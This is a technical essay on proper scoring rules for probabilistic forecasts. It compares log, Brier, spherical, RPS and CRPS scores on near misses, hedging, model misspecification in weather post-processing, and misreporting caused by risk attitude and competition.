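Wheatcroft argues, against Constantinou and Fenton, that a single result can't show which of two forecasts is better. In Constantinou and Fenton's first match, one forecast gave a home win a probability of 1, and the other gave it 0.9 and a draw 0.1. The home team won, and Constantinou and Fenton preferred the first forecast. But if the true probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, the second forecast was exactly right, and repeated matches with those probabilities would eventually produce a draw, which the first forecast treated as impossible.

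Wheatcroft also disputes the last pair in the table. If a home win had been certain all along, RPS would still have given the better score to the forecast with only 0.57 on it, because that forecast put probability on a draw that could not happen. The ranking is also fragile, since moving just 0.03 of that forecast's probability from the draw to the away win reverses it. As for the bet, Wheatcroft answers that a gambler who bets against away wins should score the forecasts of an away win separately.

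More broadly, Wheatcroft takes the main aim of scores to be finding the better of two forecasters, and asks whether sensitivity to distance helps. A home win gives little or no information about how likely a draw was, so Wheatcroft sees no basis for rewarding the probability a forecast gave to a draw. That leaves the probability the forecast gave to the actual result, and the log score is the only proper score that depends on that probability alone.

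Two simulations tested this. The first used the five pairs of forecasts. For each match in a series, the computer picked one forecast of the pair at random and drew the result from it. A "perfect" forecaster always reported the forecast that had produced the result, and an "imperfect" one always reported the other. Wheatcroft counted how often each score gave the perfect forecaster the better average. The log score generally did best. RPS did clearly worse than both other scores on the fourth match, the middle pair in the table.

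The reason is how each score treats home wins. Both forecasts in that pair give a home win a probability of 0.6, so a home win is no evidence about which of them is right. It doesn't affect the comparison under the log and Brier scores, but under RPS it favours the forecast that gives a draw more probability, whether or not that forecast is the true one. Home wins are 60% of the results, so they add a good deal of noise. By a normal approximation, RPS needs about 60% more matches than either of the other scores to be equally reliable.

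For a second, more realistic simulation, Wheatcroft turned bookmakers' odds for more than 30,000 English league matches into probabilities, and repeatedly drew one set as the truth and a similar set as the imperfect forecast. When the two sets differed by less than 0.01 or 0.025 per outcome on average, the log score identified the perfect forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then RPS. With looser limits of 0.05 and 0.1, the log score still tended to do significantly better than the other two, which generally did not differ significantly from each other.

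The log score's success was expected. A lower total log loss means a higher likelihood. When exactly one of two forecasters reports the true probabilities, and each is equally likely to be that forecaster, choosing the one with the higher likelihood is right at least as often as any other method, apart from ties. The first simulation meets these conditions and the second comes close, so both show how much worse RPS performs in a setting that suits the log score.

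Real forecasters are never perfect, and Wheatcroft leaves open which kinds of imperfect forecast a score should favour. If two models always give the correct disease grade the same probability, the log score rates them equally however much data there is, even if one puts the remaining probability on the neighbouring grade and the other puts it at the far end of the scale. This is a serious limitation if distant errors do more harm than near ones.

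### Outcomes at the median

Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, makes a different complaint about CRPS, which is that a forecast gets its best score when the outcome falls at its median, even if it gives the median no probability. For a given forecast, the spread term is the same whatever the outcome, so the loss varies only with the outcome's average distance from the forecast, and that distance is smallest at the median.

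Du's example uses two forecasts with the same two-humped shape but different centres. The second forecast has one of its humps near the centre of the first, between the first's two humps. An outcome there was far more probable under the second forecast, yet CRPS gives the first the better score. In a simpler and more extreme case, one forecast gives 9 and 11 a probability of one half each, another does the same for 10 and 20, and the outcome is 10. The first forecast gets the better CRPS, 0.5 against 2.5, even though it ruled out 10 and the second gave it a probability of one half.

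Whether this is a fault depends on what the number is for. If it is the number of dinner guests, a host who relied on the first forecast would be off by at most one chair, while the second might leave ten spare chairs. If it is a door code, the first forecast is useless.

Du adds that CRPS can mislead when it is used to fit a model. For example, the outcome might always be 0, while the model predicts a distribution with two peaks and can only shift it left or right. Fitting with CRPS then puts the gap between the peaks at 0, where the model gives the outcome almost no probability, whereas fitting with the log score puts a peak there. A model that could change the distribution's shape would put all the probability on 0 under either score. The two fits differ only because the model can't express the right answer, but such limits are common in practice.

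Du's examples also contradict the usual claim that CRPS always gives credit for high probability near the outcome. Staël von Holstein showed in 1970 that RPS is sensitive to distance, but admitted that this result depended on a rather restrictive definition of "more distant" and that RPS would fail under another definition.

Non-local scores that are not distance-sensitive can do worse. In another of Du's examples, one forecast is a normal curve centred at −3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other is centred at 3 with a standard deviation of 1. For an outcome of −5, the Brier score (in its density version) favours the forecast centred at 3. Both forecasts gave the outcome very little probability, so the Brier score's penalty for concentration, which is heavier for the narrower curve, decides the comparison. CRPS gives the forecast centred at −3 a loss of 1.72 and the other a loss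 of 7.44.

### What counts as near

A distance-sensitive score measures distance on some scale, and Du shows that changing the scale can change how forecasts rank. Du's example uses wind power, which depends on the cube of wind speed. When the wind speed is between 11.5 and about 11.9, CRPS reverses its ranking of two forecasts if it scores speed cubed instead of speed. The same reversal can happen with two single-value forecasts. If the forecasts are 10 and 13 and the wind speed is 11.6, the second is closer in speed, with an error of 1.4 against 1.6, but the first is closer in speed cubed, with an error of 561 against 636. The log score does not have this problem for forecasts with densities, because a smooth change of scale multiplies both densities at the outcome by the same factor.

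Changing units, such as from metres per second to kilometres per hour, multiplies every CRPS by the same number, as Bolin and Wallin note, so the rankings stay the same. The ranking can change only when equal steps on one scale become unequal steps on the other. In that case someone has to decide whether an error of 1 metre per second matters more in a strong wind than in a light one. For an electricity company it does, so the company should score power rather than wind speed. RPS involves a similar choice, because it weights every step between neighbouring grades equally unless the developer sets other weights.

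Bolin and Wallin found a further problem with averaging CRPS over many cases. Suppose a model predicts two quantities whose true distributions are normal, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. If the model reports standard deviations twice as large as they should be, the expected CRPS rises by about 0.009 for the first quantity and 0.092 for the second. The relative mistake is the same, but it counts ten times as much where the outcome is more uncertain. A model can therefore get a better average CRPS than another by doing well on the most uncertain cases, even if it is much worse on the rest. Questions with numerical answers of very different sizes, such as the number of moons a planet has and the population of a country, would cause the same problem.

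One common remedy is to divide the improvement in average score by a reference forecaster's average score, but the result is generally improper. Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled CRPS, which as a loss is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|.

The first term measures the error relative to the forecast's spread. A forecaster could shrink this term by widening the forecast, so the second term penalizes wide forecasts. The score is proper, and reporting twice the right standard deviation now worsens it by about 0.137 for both quantities.

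The scaled version is not always preferable. Bolin and Wallin give the example of counting disease cases in counties of different sizes. Ordinary CRPS gives more weight to errors in large counties, where more people are affected. The scaled version removes that weighting, so each person in a small county counts for more.

### Closeness to the truth in epistemology

Philosophers have also argued over near misses. Many epistemologists measure the accuracy of a person's credences with a proper score and try to derive the rules of rational belief from the goal of accuracy. Others study verisimilitude, how close a false theory comes to the truth. Oddie, in *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, argues that the two projects conflict.

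Oddie's central principle, Proximity, is that a person who has spread their credence over several possibilities never becomes less accurate by moving all of it to whichever of those is closest to the truth. Oddie proves that no proper score can satisfy Proximity if the score is bounded, treats a claim and its negation alike, and adds up weighted losses over individual claims.

The proof depends on the loss such a score assigns to a credence of one half. Someone with that credence who reported 0 would expect half the maximum loss. Reporting one half must have a lower expected loss, so the loss at one half is less than half the maximum. Now suppose tomorrow will be hot and rainy. One person splits their credence equally between "hot and dry" and "cool and rainy", and so has a credence of one half in heat and one half in rain. Their two losses add up to less than the maximum loss on a single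 claim. Another person is certain of "hot and dry", so they have no loss on heat and the maximum loss on rain. Both false possibilities are equally close to the truth, so Proximity requires the second person to count as at least as accurate as the first, but the score gives the second person the larger loss. This calculation scores only the claims about heat and rain, and it assumes a bounded score. Oddie's proof establishes the same conflict for other weightings and without assuming a bounded score.

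Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, replies that Proximity is false. On Dunn's view, the person who is certain of "hot and dry" has overcommitted to one falsehood, which is a worse mistake than hesitating between several. Closeness to the truth is one part of accuracy, and how a person distributes credence among falsehoods is another. This seems right, because without the second part, someone torn between two false answers could improve their accuracy just by picking one and becoming certain of it.

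Dunn's own proposal is to add up proper scores for individual claims, with more weight on the claims that matter. A forecaster might move credence from "neither rain nor wind" to "exactly one of them" before a day that turns out to have both. This brings the forecaster closer to the truth if the claims that matter are "it will rain" and "it will be windy", but further from it if the claim that matters is "there will be both or neither". So what counts as near depends on someone's interests, as it did with wind speed and wind power.

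Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, applies this idea to quantities, using the number of planets as the example. Giving weight only to claims of the form "there are at most k planets", and scoring each with the Brier score, produces RPS. Schoenfield proves that if two forecasts differ only by a swap of the probabilities of two outcomes on the same side of the truth, the forecast with the larger probability on the nearer outcome gets the better score.

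The result doesn't extend to outcomes on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose there are three planets, and a forecast gives the numbers one to five probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0). Moving the 0.3 from two planets to five puts it further from the truth, yet improves the RPS from 1.17 to 0.90, because almost all the probability was on numbers that were too low and the move makes the forecast more balanced. Schoenfield identifies evenness as the other quality the score measures. If two forecasts give the truth the same probability and are equally even in a precise sense, the one closer to the truth scores better. Scoring by average distance alone would favor the closer forecast in every such case, but that rule is improper.

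Evenness may have practical value too. Schoenfield considers people who must bet on claims without knowing the odds in advance. If every set of odds is equally likely, a credence of x in a false claim loses x²/2 on average. Two credences of 0.3 in false claims therefore lose half as much in total as a single credence of 0.6. This justifies RPS without relying on intuitions about near misses, because RPS measures the average loss from using a forecast to make decisions about thresholds, such as whether at most 15 people will come to a party. If the host wants to know whether the guests can pair up for a game, 13 is closer to 15 than 14 is, because both are odd, and RPS over the number of guests is the wrong score.

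Many sets of answers have no natural order. In *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, McCutcheon proves that any finite set of outcomes with a distance between each pair has a strictly proper score that respects closeness, in a sense the paper defines. The construction merges two outcomes into one, takes the log score of the simplified forecast, and repeats this for every pair, giving closer pairs more weight. If the truth is one member of a close pair, probability on the other counts as correct in a heavily weighted part of the score. Like the log score, this score has no upper limit, and McCutcheon leaves open whether a bounded version exists. The wider dispute continues in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, where Mărginean (2026) argues, against Oddie, for combining the two projects.

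Although RPS gives credit for near misses, people who shift their credence towards the most likely answer raise their expected loss, as judged by their original credences. Schoenfield imagines someone whose evidence supports a credence of 0.9 that there are eight planets and 0.1 that there is one. With one to eight planets possible, moving the 0.1 from one planet to seven lowers the RPS loss by 0.06 if there are eight, because seven is closer to eight, but raises it by 1.14 if there is only one. At the person's original credences, the move raises the expected loss by 0.06.

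## Whether crediting near misses rewards hedging

Under a strictly proper score, a forecaster who can report any probabilities and wants the best expected score should report their actual credences, even if the score gives credit for near misses. A forecaster torn between a low outcome and a high one therefore does worse by shifting probability to the middle. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient's disease is equally likely to be mild or severe and certainly not moderate, so the credences over the three grades are (0.5, 0, 0.5). Reporting them gives an expected ranked probability score (RPS) of 0.5, where lower is better. Moving half of the probability to the middle, (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), raises the expected score to 0.625, and claiming certainty in the middle grade raises it to 1. The same holds for CRPS, the continuous version of RPS.

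The worry is more justified in other situations. Some distance-based losses are not proper, and they reward false reports. A trained model may also be unable to express the right probabilities, and then the score determines which wrong ones it reports.

### What forecasters have meant by hedging

Part of the disagreement is about the word "hedging". Murphy and Epstein published a note on hedging in 1967, two years before Epstein introduced RPS. Jolliffe's *Playing the score* quotes two statements from the note that seem to conflict. One is that meteorologists should not hedge, because their probabilities should express their true beliefs. The other, which goes back to a panel discussion reported in 1952, is that a meteorologist who faces a particular scoring system "can, and should, be expected to 'hedge'" to get the best possible score. Jolliffe points out that both can be true if weather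 services use only scores that hedging can't improve, which for probability forecasts means proper scores.

In 1978 Murphy defined hedging as any difference between a forecaster's judgement and forecast. This is much broader than the everyday meaning, which Jolliffe gives as betting on the opposite side to limit one's losses. By Murphy's definition, a forecaster with a credence of 0.8 who reports 1 is hedging, although few people would call a claim of certainty a hedge. Jolliffe and Stephenson use the word this way in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, where they write that absolute error makes it advantageous to hedge forecasts to 0 or 1. A forecaster who reports their true credence of 50% is honest, but is hedging in the everyday sense.

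Murphy's definition of hedging is even stranger when applied to forecasts without probabilities. If a forecaster thinks rain has a 70% chance but can only forecast "rain" or "no rain", the forecast can't match the belief. Jolliffe notes that such a forecaster always hedges in Murphy's sense, even though the forecast is more definite than the belief and the forecaster isn't trying to improve a score. Murphy concluded that people who want to eliminate hedging should ask for probabilities.

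Jolliffe also describes a case in which a forecaster with little skill gets a better score by switching to an unskilled forecast. Suppose an event happens 30% of the time. Under the binary Brier score, always reporting 30% gives an average loss of 0.21, always reporting 50% gives 0.25, and always reporting 0% gives 0.30. None of these forecasts shows any skill, and some meteorologists have wanted scores to be "equitable", meaning that all unskilled forecasts do equally well on average. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that a proper score for yes-or-no events can't be equitable if it is an average over separate forecasts. Under an equitable score of this kind, every constant report would have the same expected score when the event happens 30% of the time, so a forecaster with a credence of 0.3 would lose nothing by reporting some other number, and the score would not be strictly proper.

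A proper score will always reward forecasters who know only an event's base rate for reporting it. The base rate is their honest credence, so the report is cautious but not false. Jolliffe (2008), in *The impenetrable hedge*, observes that people usually treat it as obvious that hedging is undesirable. That is reasonable for reports that misstate the forecaster's credence, but not for reports that are cautious because the forecaster is uncertain.

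Some scores reward false caution. The Brier skill score is one minus the ratio of a forecaster's average Brier loss to that of a reference forecast, which is often the share of events that happened in the same sample. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that the score with this reference is proper only in the limit of a large sample. In a small sample, the incentive to hedge can be large. If a forecaster has a credence of 0.8 in each of three independent events, the best report for each is 0.6, leaving out the cases where all or none of them happen, for which the score is undefined. The ratio gives the forecaster's errors the same weight whether one or two events happen, but in most of the undefined cases all three happen, and including those would have favoured a higher report. Distance plays no part in this effect, since the events are yes-or-no.

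### Distances that reward false certainty

The simplest distance-based loss is CRPS without its deduction for spread, which is the average distance from the outcome j, Σᵢ fᵢ|i − j|. It favours putting all the probability on the median. Suppose the doctor's credences are now (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The honest report has an expected loss of 0.96, while certainty in the middle grade has an expected loss of 0.80, the lowest possible. The loss therefore rewards the doctor for claiming to be certain of the grade they think least likely. This report is a hedge in one sense, because it is more central than the credences, but it is also as overconfident as a report can be. Under RPS the honest report does better, with an expected loss of 0.48 compared with 0.80 for certainty in the middle grade.

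The same loss often appears as the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. This treats two distributions as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. If there is a single correct answer j, the second pile is all at j, so the only option is to move everything there. The work is again Σᵢ fᵢ|i − j|, so the plain Wasserstein distance to a single correct answer is improper.

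For ordered outcomes one step apart, the same distance can also be written as

Σₖ |Fₖ − Oₖ|,

the sum of the gaps between the cumulative forecast and the cumulative outcome. If we square each gap before adding, the result is RPS. The two formulas look so similar that it is easy to mistake one for the other, but only the squared one is proper.

With absolute gaps, the loss at each threshold is the absolute error of a yes-or-no forecast. The expected loss is lowest when the model reports 0 for a credence below one half and 1 for a credence above it. If the credences are (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), the cumulative credences are 0.4 and 0.6, so the best cumulative reports are 0 and 1, which put all the probability on the middle grade. With squared gaps, the loss at each threshold is the binary Brier score, and the best cumulative reports are 0.4 and 0.6 themselves. Wilson (2008), in *Another look at proper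 scoring rules for probability forecasts*, similarly classes RPS and CRPS as proper scores for weather forecasts and separates them from losses based on absolute error.

Squaring the distances, so that the loss is Σᵢ fᵢ(i − j)², doesn't help, because the best report then puts all the probability on the mean instead of the median. Galdran's score, which squares the total, is also improper. A developer who adopts a distance loss, for example to train the digits that a language model writes, needs to check which version it is.

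The Wasserstein distance works well when the target is a whole distribution. Suppose ten doctors grade the same scan, and four say mild, two say moderate and four say severe. If the training target is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), the distance is zero only when the model's forecast matches it exactly. But if each training step uses one randomly chosen doctor's grade as the correct answer, the average loss is lowest when the model assigns probability 1 to "moderate". The two cases differ only in whether the grades are averaged before the distance is computed or the distances are averaged afterward. With a proper score, the best forecast would be the same either way.

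### When the model can't report the truth

The result for free forecasters doesn't apply to a model whose form or incomplete training prevents it from reporting the right probabilities. Such a model differs from one that lacks information. If nothing in a scan distinguishes mild from severe cases, the right forecast for that scan is (0.5, 0, 0.5), and a model can learn to report it.

Suppose the true probabilities are (0.5, 0, 0.5), and the model can produce only a centred report or a lopsided one. The table gives the expected losses.

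| Report | RPS | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.293 |
| Centred (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1.386 | 0.592 |
| Lopsided (0.75, 0, 0.25) | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.837 | 0.368 |

All four scores rank the honest report first, as they must. The Brier, log and spherical scores put the lopsided report clearly ahead of the centred one, which gives half its probability to an outcome that never happens. The two reports tie under RPS, and a centred report with slightly less probability on the middle outcome, (0.26, 0.48, 0.26), would beat the lopsided one, with an expected loss of 0.615.

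The reason is each score's divergence, the extra expected loss from reporting one distribution when another is true. For the Brier score, the divergence is the squared distance between the two distributions, which is 0.375 for the centred report and 0.125 for the lopsided one. For the spherical score, it depends on the angle between them, about 55 degrees for the centred report and 27 for the lopsided one.

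The middle outcome never happens, so the log score's divergence has no term for it. The centred report does badly because the probability it puts there is taken from the two outcomes that can happen. It halves the probability of each, for an extra loss of ln 2, or 0.693. The lopsided report halves one but multiplies the other by 1.5, for an extra loss of only 0.144.

For RPS, the divergence is the sum of the squared errors in the cumulative probabilities. The centred report moves 0.25 of the probability up one step from the bottom and 0.25 down one step from the top, so it is off by 0.25 at each of the two thresholds. The lopsided report moves 0.25 from the top to the bottom, past both thresholds, so it is also off by 0.25 at each. In effect, RPS treats moving 0.5 of the probability one step the same as moving 0.25 two steps. For example, the probability that the disease is worse than mild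 should be 0.5, but the centred report gives 0.75 and the lopsided report gives 0.25, so they are equally wrong.

More generally, RPS penalises errors less when they cancel out over a short distance. Suppose ten ordered outcomes are equally likely. One report alternates between 0.15 and 0.05, and another gives 0.15 to each of the first five outcomes and 0.05 to each of the last five. The log, Brier and spherical scores give both reports the same expected score, because both contain the same ten numbers. RPS adds an expected loss of 0.0125 for the first and 0.2125 for the second, 17 times as much. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a general version of this for CRPS and related scores. If the error in a forecast is split into waves, CRPS weights each wave by the square of its length, so it penalises long waves far more than short ones.

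### One normal curve for two peaks

It might seem to follow that a distance-sensitive score will make a simple model put its probability in the middle, and that the log score will not. This is only sometimes true. Suppose half of the outcomes form a narrow peak around −1 and half form one around 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model can report only a single normal curve. It is free to choose the centre and the width. With unlimited data, the four scores lead to these fits (using the density versions of the Brier and spherical scores):

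| Score | Centre | Standard deviation | Probability between −0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0 | 1.00 | 38% |
| CRPS | 0 | 1.20 | 32% |
| Brier | −1 or 1 | 0.20 | under 1% |
| Spherical | −1 or 1 | 0.10 | under 1% |

Both the log score and CRPS lead the model to put about a third of its probability in the middle region, where the true probability is almost zero. The log score leads it to put more there than CRPS does.

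For a normal curve, the expected log loss is, apart from a constant,

ln σ + E(Y − μ)² / (2σ²).

When the forecast is a normal curve, the average log score, treated as a loss, is lowest where μ and σ equal the mean and standard deviation of the data, however many peaks the data have. A narrow curve centred on one peak would score very badly because it would give almost no probability to outcomes at the other peak.

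Minimising CRPS also centres the curve at zero, because for any given width the average distance between the curve and the outcomes is smallest there. The best width balances this distance against the reward for spread. As the peaks become infinitely thin, that width approaches 1/√(ln 2), or 1.20. This fit is wider than the one from the log score, but CRPS would be about 0.60 at either width.

When the peaks are this thin, the Brier and spherical scores favor a narrow curve at one of them, because it earns a large reward for half of the outcomes and its loss on the other half is limited. The resulting model assigns almost no probability to outcomes that happen half the time, which is the opposite of hedging. With broad enough peaks, these scores too favor a curve in the middle.

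Whether a restricted model ends up in the middle therefore depends on which reports it can produce, as well as on whether the scoring rule is local or sensitive to distance. In Du's two-peaked example, where the model could only shift its forecast, the log score favored putting a peak on the true value and CRPS did not. A model limited to a single normal curve could produce such a peak only by assigning very little probability to half of the outcomes.

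Another of Du's examples shows CRPS favouring the more confident of two wrong forecasts. The outcomes come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Both forecasts have the right centre, but one's standard deviation is too large by some factor and the other's is too small by the same factor. If the factor is 2, the expected CRPS is 0.656 for the wide forecast and 0.610 for the narrow one. The log score ranks them the other way, at 1.74 for the wide and 2.23 for the narrow. The Brier score also favours the wide forecast, and the spherical score rates them equally. Du warns that this doesn't show a general preference for wide or narrow forecasts under any of the scores. But it does show that credit for near misses doesn't always favour more spread.

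### Likelihood against minimum CRPS in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have much practical experience with this choice. A weather service runs its model many times from slightly different starting points to produce an ensemble of perhaps 50 forecasts. Ensembles are often biased and usually too narrow, so statisticians fit a regression that turns the ensemble's average and spread into a corrected probability curve. They can fit it by minimising either the average log score, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood, or the average CRPS.

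Minimum CRPS estimation became popular after a 2005 paper by Gneiting and colleagues, who found that maximum likelihood produced forecasts that were too wide. The usual explanation is that outliers on a few days can force a likelihood fit to widen its forecasts for every day. Under a normal forecast, an outcome 5 standard deviations from the centre has a log loss 12.5 higher than one at the centre, and at 10 standard deviations the difference is 50. CRPS grows only roughly in proportion to the distance, from about 4.4 standard deviations for the first outcome to 9.4 for the second.

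Suppose forecast errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 on 95% of days and 5 on the rest. If the model must use a single normal curve for all days, maximizing likelihood gives it a standard deviation of 1.48, and minimizing CRPS gives it 1.08. The CRPS fit has much better 90% intervals, which contain 89.2% of outcomes, compared with 95.5% for the likelihood fit. But errors larger than 5 happen about once in 63 days, and both fits make them too rare. The likelihood fit puts them at about once in 1,300 days, and the CRPS fit at about once in 280,000. The CRPS fit is therefore the better choice for planning for ordinary days, but it would badly mislead someone insuring against disasters.

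Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018) compared the two methods on real temperatures in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*. They used six years of forecasts for 11 sites in central Europe, from 6 to 96 hours ahead, and fitted 311 regressions, one for each usable combination of site and lead time. They tested each regression on days left out of the fitting, for a total of 581,076 forecasts.

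With normal curves, the methods differed as the calculation above would suggest. At an Alpine site the paper examines closely, minimum CRPS gave narrower forecasts at every lead time. For some lead times, the 90% intervals from likelihood contained too many of the observed temperatures, and those from minimum CRPS contained too few. In the 24-hour forecasts, too many observations fell near the centre of the curves under both methods, more so for likelihood. The minimum-CRPS forecasts also had too many observations in the tails. Each method did better on the score it had minimised.

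Gebetsberger and colleagues then replaced the normal curve with a Student's t distribution, whose extra parameter allows heavier tails. At the Alpine site, the two methods then gave almost the same forecasts, with much better calibration. Across all 311 regressions, the change improved CRPS in 80% of the models fitted by minimum CRPS and 86% of those fitted by likelihood. It improved the log score in 93% and 97%, respectively. Most of the disagreement between the scores had come from the shape of the curve.

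Gebetsberger and colleagues found support for this in a simulation. They drew 5,000 temperatures from a logistic distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails than a normal distribution, and repeated this 1,000 times. When they fitted normal curves, both methods widened the forecasts to account for the extremes, and likelihood widened them more. When they fitted logistic curves, both methods recovered the true parameters on average, and the likelihood estimates varied slightly less between repetitions.

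That last result reflects a disadvantage of minimum CRPS when the model is right. If the data are normal, a large-sample calculation shows that minimum CRPS needs about 5% more data than maximum likelihood to estimate the mean equally well, and about 24% more to estimate the standard deviation. Outliers carry useful information about the standard deviation when the model is right, even though they make maximum likelihood fragile when it is wrong.

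In studies of wind speed, practical concerns have also influenced the choice between CRPS and likelihood. *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed* (2015) notes that forecasters often consider CRPS more appropriate because it is less sensitive to outliers, but it also tests likelihood because fitting its mixture of two distributions by minimum CRPS took so much computation. *Comparison of nonhomogeneous regression models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* (2013) uses minimum CRPS to fit a normal distribution cut off at zero. For a distribution designed for extreme values, it uses likelihood, which proved more numerically stable for that family.

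Overly wide forecasts also occur outside weather forecasting. Roordink and Hess report in *Scoring rule nets* that regression models trained by likelihood can overestimate variance to an unacceptable degree, mostly when they predict several quantities at once. In these cases the local score produces the wider forecasts, and people use the distance-sensitive score to make them sharper.

Gebetsberger and colleagues treat a difference between the two methods' fits as a sign that the model's distribution has the wrong shape. They advise changing the distribution instead of the score, and do not recommend one method over the other.

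## Reasons to misreport that come from outside the score

Under a strictly proper score, an honest report is best for a forecaster who wants the best expected score and can't affect the outcome. A false report can be best for a forecaster who dislikes risk, wants to beat a rival, or can change the outcome, even if that forecaster is free to report any probabilities.

### Attitude to risk

Suppose a forecaster of a yes-or-no event receives one minus the binary Brier loss as a payment. A report of r then pays 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. If the forecaster has a credence of p and values money according to a utility function U, the expected utility is

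pU(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p)U(1 − r²).

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × U′(1 − (1 − r)²) / U′(1 − r²).

The reported odds are the forecaster's own odds multiplied by the ratio of the marginal utilities at the two payments. Marginal utility is how much a little extra money is worth to the forecaster. If utility is proportional to money, the ratio is 1 and the best report is the forecaster's own probability, p.

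If utility is the square root of the payment, extra money is worth less to someone who already has more. With a credence of 0.8, the best report is then about 0.74. It pays 0.93 if the event happens and 0.46 if it doesn't, while the honest report pays 0.96 and 0.36. The forecaster accepts a slightly lower average payment for a smaller gamble. If utility is the square of the payment, the forecaster likes risk, and the best report r for a credence p is 3p − 1 wherever that lies between 0 and 1. A forecaster with a credence of 0.6 reports 0.8, and one with a credence of two thirds or more reports 1.

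Winkler and Murphy described both effects in *Nonlinear Utility and the Probability Score* (1970). Bickel cites a calculation they published in 1971, in which a risk-averse forecaster with a credence of 0.9 does best to report 0.64.

Real people also misreport in a way that this theory doesn't predict. *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment that paid 93 people by the Brier score to report probabilities that the experimenters already knew, ranging from 0.05 to 1. The correct answer was one half in 5% of cases, but people reported one half in 15.3%. *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs* (Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker, 2011) explains such clustering by pessimism. A report of one half pays 0.75 whatever happens. Moving the report slightly in either direction adds a small amount to one payment and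 takes the same amount from the other, so a pessimist who gives the better payment a weight below one half won't move it. A range of credences then leads to the same report, which therefore doesn't reveal the credence. The paper's remedy is to add a fixed sum to one of the payments, so that the same outcome always pays more and no report is free of risk.

Bickel compared the log, Brier and spherical scores for risk-averse forecasters, after rescaling each to pay 1 for certainty in the right answer and 0 for equal probabilities. The log score usually distorted reports least and the spherical score most. For example, with two outcomes, a credence of 0.8 and utility −e^(−x) for a payment of x, the best reports are 0.64 under the log score, 0.61 under the Brier score and 0.60 under the spherical score. Locality can't explain these differences, because every score is local when there are two outcomes.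 The log score distorts reports less because its payments for right and wrong answers differ by less than those of the other two scores, unless the report is around 0.9 or higher.

The size of the payments affects the reports more than the choice of score does. If the payments are a tenth as large, all three reports rise to between 0.76 and 0.77. According to Bickel, Jensen and Peterson found in 1973 that higher stakes lowered the probability human subjects gave to the most likely statement, while the choice among the three scores made little difference. Smaller stakes don't help someone with square-root utility, though, because their best report is the same for a prize of one dollar as for a thousand.

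With more than two outcomes, risk aversion moves the ratios between the reported probabilities closer to 1. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove this for a broad class of proper scores and give an example with credences of (0.3, 0.05, 0.65). Under the log score, with the same utility function as above, the best report is proportional to the square roots of the credences, which gives (0.347, 0.142, 0.511).

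Their proof assumes that relabelling the outcomes doesn't change the score, which excludes the ranked probability score (RPS). The result does change when the score is sensitive to distance. Suppose three ordered outcomes are equally likely and the payment is 1 − RPS/2. The honest report pays 0.89 if the middle outcome occurs but only 0.72 if either end does. A forecaster with square-root utility can reduce the gap by reporting (0.344, 0.312, 0.344). Under the log, Brier and spherical scores, the honest report pays the same whichever outcome occurs, so the forecaster has no reason to change it. Credit for near misses therefore creates a new distortion here, which moves probability away from the middle. Jensen and Peterson's experiment used the other three scores, so it can't show whether people respond this way.

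Sandroni and Shmaya describe one remedy, in which the forecaster receives one of two fixed rewards and a better score raises the chance of getting the larger one. A forecaster who prefers the larger reward then wants the best chance of getting it, whatever their attitude to risk. A model trained to minimise its average loss is already risk-neutral, although normalising the rewards in reinforcement learning can undo this.

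### Competition for a prize

Many forecasting tournaments give a prize only to the forecaster with the best total score, which can give forecasters a reason to misreport. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters whose credences in an event are 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the forecaster with credence 0.8 wins only if the event doesn't happen, and so believes the chance of winning is 0.2. By reporting 0.91 instead, that forecaster wins if the event happens, and so believes the chance is 0.8.

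Lichtendahl and Winkler had modelled a milder version in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007). Two forecasters predict one event, and each cares about both a payment from a proper score and a bonus for beating the other. The more a forecaster cares about winning, the less the proper score influences the report, which usually moves closer to 0 or 1. Real competitors also take their rivals into account. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 Kaggle data-science contest to predict college basketball games, modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

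For a single yes-or-no event, the choice of proper score doesn't affect who wins, because the winner is always whoever gave the actual outcome more probability. With three or more outcomes, the winner can depend on the score, but the incentive to misreport remains. Suppose two forecasters both have credences of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) over three ordered outcomes, and one reports them. The other can report (0.505, 0.315, 0.18) and win unless the third outcome occurs. This works under the log, Brier, spherical and ranked probability scores, and raises the chance of winning from the one half that a tie would give to 0.8.

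*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) notes that prizes for the top places distort forecasts more when there are fewer questions. But Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that, under the Brier score, a much better forecaster can gain by hedging however many questions there are. Suppose each of ten questions has one answer with a probability of 0.9. One forecaster knows these probabilities, and the only rival reports 0.5 every time. If the informed forecaster reports 0.9, they win 95.9% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Reporting 0.7 raises this to 99.3%, even though it worsens their average Brier loss from 0.09 to 0.13, because each unlikely outcome then adds less to the loss.

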